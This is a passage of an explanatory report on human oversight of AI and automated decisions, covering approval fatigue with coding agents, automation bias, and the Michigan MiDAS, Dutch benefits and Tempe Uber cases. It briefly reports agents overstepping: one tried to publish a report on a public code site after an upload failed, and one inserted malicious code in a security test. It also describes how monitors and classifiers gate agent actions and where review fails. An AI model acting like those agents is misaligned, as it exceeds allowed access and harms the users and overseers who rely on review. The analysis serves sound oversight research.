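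When users approve requests routinely, a logged approval is no longer evidence that anyone read the command or judged it safe. Users may also lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes unusual requests harder to recognise. Some then stop checking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

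### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build and use agents makes good oversight harder, and that using agents then wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that someone who asks an agent to fix a program wants the work finished but is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. The information needed for that judgment is spread over long reasoning traces, plans and tool calls that appear faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

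Mitchell and colleagues argue that these shortcuts have lasting effects, because people who leave the thinking to an agent get less practice looking for evidence and questioning conclusions. This applies Bainbridge's argument about deskilling to agents.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an AI has done well, and may train the AI on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training can favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less reliable as a sign that the agent did the right thing.

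Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind |
| Decision design | The agent acts freely within set limits and presents related actions together for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer checks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or plants known errors |
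| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving, and have no output targets that discourage careful checking |

Some of these measures depend on each other. Asking for a written opinion before an important decision may make people think, but asking for one before each of 2,000 actions would only add to the fatigue. An organisation therefore has to reduce the number of decisions before it adds steps to the ones that remain. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. People who know their employer measures review time can also leave a window open for longer.

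One argument is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The counterargument is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. So far, many Claude Code users have responded to the checks by turning them off.

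Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say they won't solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations in detail and no display can make up for an exhausting shift. To the possible objection that well-aligned agents won't need supervision, they reply that nobody has yet built agents reliable enough to go without it, and that training on the approvals of inattentive people could make matters worse.

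*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* has good support for its claim that current agents are hard to oversee. Its claim about lasting harm is less certain, since much of the evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than from people who oversaw it, and the colonoscopy studies of deskilling have conflicting results. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% within a single session, which suggests tiredness or habit more than lost skill, so a break might reverse it. The work is a position paper that draws its remedies from earlier research and doesn't test them on people who oversee agents.

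### Asking people about fewer things

The best way to handle the volume of an AI's actions is to require human approval for only some of them. An organisation can let an agent read files and run tests freely, but require approval before it deletes data, spends money or publishes anything, however confident the agent is. Choosing which actions need approval only requires knowing what each action could do, which is easier than predicting whether the AI has made a mistake.

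People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they read plans before deciding. It doesn't show that they catch more of the dangerous ones, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer another way of doing the work.

Automated monitors can reduce the workload further by referring only suspicious actions to a person. Suppose ten of the 2,000 daily actions are dangerous, and a monitor refers 40 actions to a reviewer, including nine of those ten. The reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Almost one in four of the referred actions is dangerous, compared with one in 200 overall, which should make the dangerous ones easier to catch because people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

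In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

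Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

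Careful human review can also work. In a 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A human maintainer caught and refused it, according to the Institute's statement in the legal news service Out-Law. Maintainers usually know the code and have the authority to reject a contribution. They also don't depend on the agent's work being accepted, whereas a user who wants a task finished has a reason to click "approve".

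In any such arrangement, people can miss dangerous actions because they see only what the monitor or the rules send them. In the example, nobody looks at the tenth dangerous action because it is among the 1,960 actions that the monitor lets through. Someone could check a random sample of 100 of those, which would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, but the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including the dangerous one. Sampling works better for finding errors that the monitor misses repeatedly.

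## How does a human reviewer create false confidence?

A human reviewer creates false confidence when people assume the review catches most of an AI's errors and so drop other precautions. Patients may stop asking questions, and reviewers may stop looking for evidence against the AI's answer. The organisation that uses the AI may test it less, and regulators may permit uses they would otherwise forbid. The evidence of this effect is weakest for patients and other affected people, who often seem unimpressed when a human reviews an AI's work.

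### Do people trust an AI more when a person reviews it?

According to In-Mind, patients may expect a doctor who reviews an AI's treatment plans to catch mistakes, consider their individual circumstances, explain the plan, give them a chance to have it changed, and answer for the result. A patient who expects all this has less reason to ask how the plan was made or to get a second opinion.

According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to see AI adopted. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study, also cites research showing that people generally prefer more human involvement.

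But one of the studies In-Mind cites found no such benefit. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read the same answers to medical questions on topics such as giving up smoking. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. The researchers told some participants that the answers came from a physician, others that they came from an AI, and the rest that they came from an AI working with a physician.

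Participants found the answers more reliable and empathetic when they thought a physician alone had written them. The gap was modest, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first of two experiments. Answers attributed to an AI with a physician got no better ratings than those attributed to an AI alone. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved, with or without a physician.

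*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) found a similar result for financial advice. Participants read identical investment reports attributed to different sources. The source had only a small effect on how credible they found the report and none on how they invested, and the report attributed to an AI under human supervision was the least credible. A second experiment examined five reasons the source might matter. The most important was whether readers inferred that someone competent had reviewed the work before they saw it.

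Using AI can also damage trust in the human. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated physicians who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than a physician whose description didn't mention AI, even if the AI only did administrative work. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people trusted a nurse's advice more than an AI's, but that the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive.

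These findings don't necessarily contradict the general preference for human involvement. People may say they want organisations to involve humans when using AI, but feel no more confident in a particular piece of advice because a human checked it. Their trust may also depend on what they believe the human's role is. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that humans would make the final decision.

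None of these experiments appears to have varied how effective the oversight was. To find out whether a reviewer creates unwarranted trust, researchers could tell people that an AI has a reviewer, vary how many errors the reviewer catches, and see whether trust changes to match. The experiments also don't show whether people ask fewer questions or complain less when they believe a human has checked the AI's work.

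### When a person only appears to decide

Affected people usually can't see how much influence a reviewer has. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore separate the question of whether a human is involved in a decision from the question of whether a human appears to be. This gives four possibilities:

| | A person influences the decision | No person influences the decision |
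|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a doctor uses a scan to make a diagnosis | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk announces a decision but can't change it |
| **The process appears automatic** | "Faux automation": workers type in receipts that an app's users think a machine reads | "Full automation": a lottery machine picks the winner |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older technology, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. A clerk who can't change an automated decision is similar, because the clerk makes it look as if a person decides. People who meet a clerk expect a good argument to make a difference, and may spend time and effort on an appeal that can't succeed. The public also can't properly debate whether to automate a kind of decision without knowing that it is already automated.

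Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept having a person present the results of an automated process in some cases. Many people would want a person to tell them that they are dying, for instance, even if a machine made the prognosis. A person can deliver that news without anyone pretending that the messenger could have changed the prognosis.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is automated in practice because the human merely rubber-stamps its output. He lists seven warning signs: reviewers may have too little time, training, information, support or authority, may have to adapt to the system instead of the system adapting to them, or may carry heavy legal liability if the system fails. As an example of time pressure, he cites the EU border agency's estimate that guards have an average of 12 seconds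 to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

Wagner also treats a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the machine as a warning sign. But as with Claude Code's permission requests, a high approval rate could mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the reviewer is careful and the AI is good.

Quasi-automation can also let an organisation avoid legal safeguards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. European data protection authorities have advised that a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement, but affected people can rarely tell how much a reviewer did.

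The EDPS illustrates quasi-automation with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017. The tool classified people as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. It helped officers decide whether to charge a suspect or offer them a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme. Officers made the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

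The EDPS doesn't report how often officers disagreed with HART, or how often they would have reached the same decision without it, so the Durham case is better evidence that quasi-automation is a risk than that it happened there. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it made decisions by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

### Reviewers who think the decision is still theirs

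People are poor at noticing how much a risk score affects them, so an officer with the final say may mistakenly believe that the score is just one more piece of information. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail or sentencing decisions. When they saw a risk score, they gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it.

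Reviewers can be too confident in the machine. Green cites research on a live face-recognition system in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

Explanations should help reviewers find an AI's errors, but they can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of AI recommendations. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation.

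Reviewers who believe their judgment is independent have no obvious reason to protect it, for example by studying the case before they look at the score. They may also stop weighing things the score leaves out, such as a defendant's family responsibilities, while believing they have considered everything.

### Organisations that count on the reviewer

Overestimating how many errors reviewers catch can lead an organisation to adopt an AI that makes its decisions worse. Suppose an agency's staff make 10,000 decisions a year and get 150 wrong. A cheaper AI would get 400 wrong by itself, which would be unacceptable, so the agency plans to have staff review every output. It expects them to catch 90% of the errors, which would leave 40. But they catch only 50%, which leaves 200, more than the staff made without the AI.

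| | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Existing process | 150 |
| AI without review | 400 |
| AI with review, as the agency expects | 40 |
| AI with review, in reality | 200 |

The agency is increasing errors by a third while thinking it is cutting them by almost three quarters. Its reviewers would have to catch 62.5% of the AI's errors just to match the old process. These figures leave out wrongful overrides, which would add more errors.

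The agency may not discover its mistake from the reviewers' work. The reviewers correct 200 errors a year, which looks like proof that review works. If the agency doesn't know the AI's true error rate and still believes that reviewers catch 90% of errors, it will conclude that only about 22 a year get through.

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing and put off improvements because they expect people to find any remaining defects, which can leave faults hidden for longer.

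An organisation can also undermine the review it relies on. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices.

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be wrong:

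| Subject | Assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| The system | It will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for | Road markings are missing or damaged |
| | It will hand unusual cases to a person | It carries on because it has no way to hand over |
| People and system together | Automation doesn't influence human judgment | The system's suggestion steers the person's choice |
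| | A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The person accepts whatever the system proposes |
| | The person has the authority to decide | Fear of the consequences deters them from overriding |
| | People and machines do better together | They combine their weaknesses |
| | The person has a workable way to override | The controls are slow or confusing |
| | Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing |
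| | Oversight can make up for the system's defects | Subtle errors get past even trained staff |
| The person | They know what to do | Nobody has told them when to intervene |
| | They are able to do it | They are distracted or overloaded |
| | They want to prevent harm | Their employer rewards speed instead |

The EDPS supports each entry with an example rather than a survey of organisations, so the list doesn't show how common these assumptions are, but it is still a useful checklist. In the agency's case, the damaging assumption was that oversight could make up for the AI's defects. The agency could have made that mistake even if its reviewers had been well trained, conscientious and free to override the AI.

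### Green's case against oversight policies

Green argues that regulators make the same mistake on a larger scale. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policy documents from around the world and reached a conclusion that depends on three premises:

1. Policymakers allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.
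3. Officials and the public nevertheless treat oversight as a protection, so they accept algorithms they would otherwise question.

He concludes that oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

The documents ask for three kinds of oversight, and Green finds problems with each. Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid this restriction by giving a human a nominal role. Many of the most controversial tools already had a human making the final decision, so these rules wouldn't affect them.

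Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion, which can make decisions worse. Green cites evidence that US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. The judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

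Green's claim that people can't do this *reliably* seems justified, because catch rates vary widely between the experiments described earlier. But people do catch some errors. Green himself mentions the main example, the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who made up for many faulty risk scores.

It is harder to show that oversight makes people accept algorithms they would otherwise question. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about the software's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

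Green finds this reasoning contradictory. If the score never changes a sentence, using it is pointless. If it does change sentences, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough to do so, and the court avoided that question by relying on the judge's discretion.

In *Loomis*, a court used human discretion to justify an algorithm, but the case doesn't prove that the court would otherwise have banned COMPAS. Similarly, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. The trust experiments suggest that the public may be harder to reassure than Green assumes, at least about medical and financial advice.

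Green's claim that regulators failed to ask for evidence is better supported. None of the policies he examined required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before using it.

### Is weak oversight better than none?

A natural reply to Green is that a reviewer who catches half of an AI's errors is better than none. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, similarly argues that oversight is a necessary safeguard, even though it can become an "illusion of control."

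Whether the reply is right depends on what would happen without the reviewer. In the agency example, if the agency would use the AI anyway, review helps by reducing errors from 400 to 200. But if the agency adopts the AI only because it trusts the reviewers, the right comparison is with the old process, and errors rise from 150 to 200.

Now suppose 100 such agencies all adopt the AI because the law accepts human review as a safeguard, and they average 200 errors each. If nobody trusted human review, perhaps 20 agencies would still adopt the AI, without reviewers, and make 400 errors each. The other 80 would keep their old process and make 150 each. The average would again be 200. In this example, the oversight policy reduces errors only if more than a fifth of the agencies would have used the AI regardless.

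Nobody seems to have measured that share for real policies. It could easily be more than a fifth where an AI saves a lot of money, and much less where a court or legislature would refuse to allow the AI without a human reviewer. The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't overturn many correct decisions. If they do, weak oversight can be worse than none even for an agency that is certain to use the AI.

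The harm comes from overestimating the reviewers, because an agency that knew they caught only half of the errors would have kept its old process. Dismissing them after the AI is in place would double the errors. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that the oversight works, before they adopt it, but he doesn't propose to abolish human oversight.

Green also claims that oversight policies would be harmful even if reviewers caught every error. A perfect reviewer of a police face-recognition system would prevent arrests based on false matches. But the system would still let police track people in public, and it would be harder to campaign against because it no longer made mistakes. This argument depends on whether such surveillance is wrong in itself, and measuring how many errors reviewers catch can't settle that. If people object to an AI only because of its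 errors, a reviewer who removes those errors gives them a good reason to accept it.

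## Why can oversight delay the discovery of faults?

Human oversight can delay the discovery of a fault, meaning a defect that keeps producing errors, because reviewers deal with errors one at a time. A reviewer may see too few cases to notice a pattern, or may correct the errors without telling the people who could fix the cause. The organisation may treat reviewed decisions as proof that the AI works, and may dismiss complaints because a person has already checked the case.

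### Too few cases to see a pattern

Suppose 20 reviewers check an AI's decisions, and each sees five cases a week from one group, such as applicants with foreign qualifications. The AI normally gets 4% of these cases wrong. Then an update introduces a fault that raises the error rate for this group to 12%.

| Per week | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Errors one reviewer can expect to see | 0.2 | 0.6 |
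| Chance that a reviewer sees no errors | 82% | 53% |
| Errors in all 100 cases | 4 | 12 |
| Errors logged, if reviewers catch half | 2 | 6 |

More than half of the reviewers will see no errors from this group in a given week, even if they would recognise any that appeared. Those who see a single error have little reason to suspect a change, since reviewers occasionally saw one before.

Someone who looked at all 100 cases together would see about 12 errors instead of the usual 4. The weekly number normally has a standard deviation of about two, so a rise of about four standard deviations is very unlikely to be chance. A single reviewer would need 20 weeks of cases, and a perfect memory for them, to get equally strong evidence.

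Pooling helps even if reviewers miss many errors. If they catch and log only half, recorded corrections rise from 2 to 6 a week, and two weeks of logs give evidence as strong as one week would if every error were logged. But reviewers also override some correct outputs, and a log may not distinguish these overrides from real corrections. If they also override 3% of correct outputs, logged overrides rise from about 4.9 to 8.6 a week, and it takes a little over five weeks to get equally strong evidence.

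Someone also has to count the errors in this group separately. If the reviewers handle 2,000 cases a week in total, and the AI still errs in 4% of the others, the fault raises total weekly errors from 80 to 88, which is within normal variation.

In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed that the AI's performance declined, even though this happened during their 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find such faults, using tools that track changes in how common a condition is and in results for different patient groups.

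### Corrections that go no further

A reviewer who corrects a wrong output has solved the problem for that patient or applicant, and may see no reason to do more. If the system stores only the final decision, the developer has no record that the AI made a mistake.

The more errors reviewers catch, the longer a fault in the AI can go unnoticed. If the 20 reviewers caught three quarters of the faulty AI's errors, three wrong decisions a week would remain. Without review, four a week would have got through even before the fault, so an organisation that waited for complaints might notice nothing unusual. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County made up for many wrong scores in this way, apparently without discovering the technical fault behind them.

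### Reviewed decisions as evidence

Organisations often judge an AI by how often its outputs match reviewers' final decisions. But if reviewers tend to accept what the AI proposes, a high match rate partly measures their deference.

The same problem arises when an AI chooses which cases people check. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 benefit applications, and 10% of each group's applications contain a mistake. The AI sends 300 applications from the first group and 100 from the second for manual checks. Staff find 30 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second, so the first group looks three times as likely to make mistakes. An AI that learns from these totals will select even more applications from that group. Dividing the mistakes by the number of checks gives a rate of 10% for both groups.

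### Complaints about a checked case

When someone complains about an AI's decision, the organisation can reply that a member of staff has already reviewed it. A careful review does make an error less likely, but organisations may overestimate by how much, as the agency in the previous section did. Decisions that people complain about are also presumably more likely than average to be wrong.

This is the hardest of the four problems to document, because organisations seldom record why they didn't take a complaint seriously.

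### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS followed fixed rules called logic trees, so it was simpler than most of today's AI. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When employers' and claimants' records didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days (14 for those who used paper), MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated they hadn't meant to give false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

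| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS begins deciding fraud cases |
| April 2014 | A judge throws out a fraud finding and blames MiDAS |
| April 2015 | The backlog of appeals peaks at more than 26,000 |
| August 2015 | The agency stops automatic fraud decisions |
| November 2015 | The US Department of Labor formally finds that they broke federal rules |
| February 2016 | The state auditor reports that judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal |
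| December 2016 | The public learns that 93% of the automatic findings reviewed so far were wrong |
| August 2017 | The agency finishes reviewing the cases |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results. Among people who hadn't appealed, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. The earlier figure of 93% came from the first 22,427 cases reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much staff helped, because the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

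Much of the delay came from a lack of oversight. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency laid off hundreds of fraud investigators when it modernised its system. Almost two thirds of the unappealed findings had no staff involvement, so no reviewer could have noticed that they were wrong. Claimants could appeal to the agency, a judge, a state commission and eventually the courts, but appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud findings. Many people didn't learn of the accusation until the 30-day deadline for appeals had passed.

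Some of the delay came from people who corrected errors without fixing their cause. A Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, quotes several judges who identified faults in MiDAS. In April 2014, one judge cleared a landscaping worker whom MiDAS had accused of fraud, although he had correctly reported leaving his job. In July, another wrote that MiDAS couldn't read the information gathered in a case. The agency took part in these appeals, yet automatic decisions continued for more than 15 months after the April ruling. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, complained that the agency had re-evaluated only appealed cases until autumn 2015, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*.

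When staff at Michigan's unemployment agency decided a fraud case, they could use the same logic trees as MiDAS, the agency's automated system, so their agreement with it was poor evidence that it was right. The agency also averaged wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then claimed benefits, averaging made it look as if they had earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they had no job. A reviewer who applied such a rule correctly would not discover that it was faulty. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement, and averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

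People whose cases had involved staff also waited longer for a correction. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 computer-only cases in 2016. It announced a full review of the cases involving staff in January 2017, after Levin raised concerns about them, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Officials may have trusted the findings in these cases more because staff had handled them, but there were other good reasons to start with the computer-only cases, including the federal ruling against automatic decisions.

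After August 2015, the agency said that trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case. John Philo, a lawyer for people accused of fraud, disputed this in Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016). He described dozens of hearings in which the employee who had signed off on a finding said they could find no basis for it. Philo represented one side, but if he was right, the agency's promise of human review hid a problem it claimed to have fixed.

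### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch benefits staff reviewed the cases that a risk model selected, but their review didn't expose the model's use of nationality. From 2013, the benefits office used the model to select new or changed childcare and housing benefit applications for staff to handle manually, according to a report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate. The model learned from experience and used dozens of indicators, including whether the applicant was Dutch.

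Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that staff had to review the benefit applications a model flagged, but received no information about why the model had given them high scores. Even a conscientious official could therefore judge an application correctly without learning that the model had selected it partly because of the applicant's nationality. Finding out whether the model selected non-Dutch applicants too often required comparing the selected applications with the rest. Amnesty International says the model's self-learning created a "discriminatory loop" in which it flagged non-Dutch nationals more frequently.

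In April 2017, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip from outside the review process that the office might be processing applicants' dual nationality. The authority investigated and reported in July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use, that the use of nationality was discriminatory.

By then the office had already stopped using the model, but for an unrelated reason. From November 2019 the office needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. Managers formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it didn't meet data protection rules.

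A second indicator related to nationality received attention even later. In December 2021, the government promised to analyse which citizens staff had reviewed after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. The letter with the results, also published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, discusses how long a person has had their citizen service number, an indicator that earlier letters hadn't explicitly addressed. Recent immigrants have presumably had their numbers for less time, so the model could have treated them differently even without the question about Dutch nationality.

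It is less clear that the manual review caused the delay. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authorities failed to act on warnings from citizens, whistle-blowers, lawyers, journalists and the National Ombudsman, and that the office refused to explain its decisions to parents.

 

The model was only one part of the scandal. Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and a missing signature could lead to a demand for a large repayment. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the parliamentary inquiry blamed the legislature, the government and the courts. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the country's highest administrative court approved the all-or-nothing approach to repayments for years despite knowing its consequences. Better-informed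 reviewers might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but they couldn't have changed the repayment rules.

### When reviewers find the fault first

Reviewers who can report problems may find a fault before any dashboard shows it. In Michigan, the agency's director turned off automatic fraud decisions because staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. She did so about three months before the formal federal finding and six months before the state auditor's report.

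MiDAS would have looked successful to anyone who judged it by the money recovered. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. In August 2015, state officials were still crediting the system with saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

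A reviewer can sometimes recognise a fault from a single case, such as an accusation that someone concealed a fact that is plainly in their file. In the example with 20 reviewers, they catch six errors per week once the fault appears. If each error has a one-in-five chance of prompting a report, the chance of at least one report in the first week is 74%. But that chance was already 36% in any week before the fault, so someone still has to check the pooled data to find out whether anything has changed.

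Reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court record doesn't make clear which director he told. Another manager testified that he and Geskey had looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud, and found that it didn't.

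The agency's consultant, CSG, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions. An examiner would review each recommendation, and a manager would have to approve any disagreement with it. Needing approval might have discouraged examiners from disagreeing, but managers would have seen the disagreements and could have compared them. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. That reluctance may have protected some claimants who had made honest mistakes.

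## Who is responsible when the overseer misses an error?

An overseer who misses an AI's error deserves blame only if they had a fair chance to notice it and could have done something about it. If their employer gave them too little time, information or authority, the people who designed the job probably deserve more of the blame. The overseer may still be blamed because they were the last person to handle the decision.

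"Responsible" can mean several things. Suppose an AI fails to flag a bleed on a head scan, a tired radiologist accepts its answer, and the patient dies.

- Causal responsibility concerns whose actions contributed to the death. The developer, the radiologist and the manager who scheduled her for a double shift may all have contributed.
- Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each of them knew and could have done.
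- Legal responsibility concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. In many countries a hospital has to pay for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong.
- Answerability is the duty to explain a decision. The radiologist may owe the family an explanation even if she doesn't deserve blame.

A hospital that writes "the radiologist is responsible" into its policy may mean only that she signs the report. After a fatal accident, people may take the policy to mean that the death was her fault.

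### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed "human error" and paid less attention to the design of the control room, or to the managers who had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

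Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the pilots had to take over from the autopilot. Elish points out that under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot has officially failed. Similarly, if an AI provider instructs hospital doctors to check every output, any wrong output that reaches a patient could look like a doctor's mistake.

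Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' complaints of pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that make the news immediately. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and relies on a few well-known accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is.

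### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car mentioned earlier hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the software's failure in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it ignored where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

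The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. By then the crash was unavoidable, and Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could only reduce the force of an impact.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time.

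Several other safeguards might have prevented the crash or made it less severe:

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What happened |
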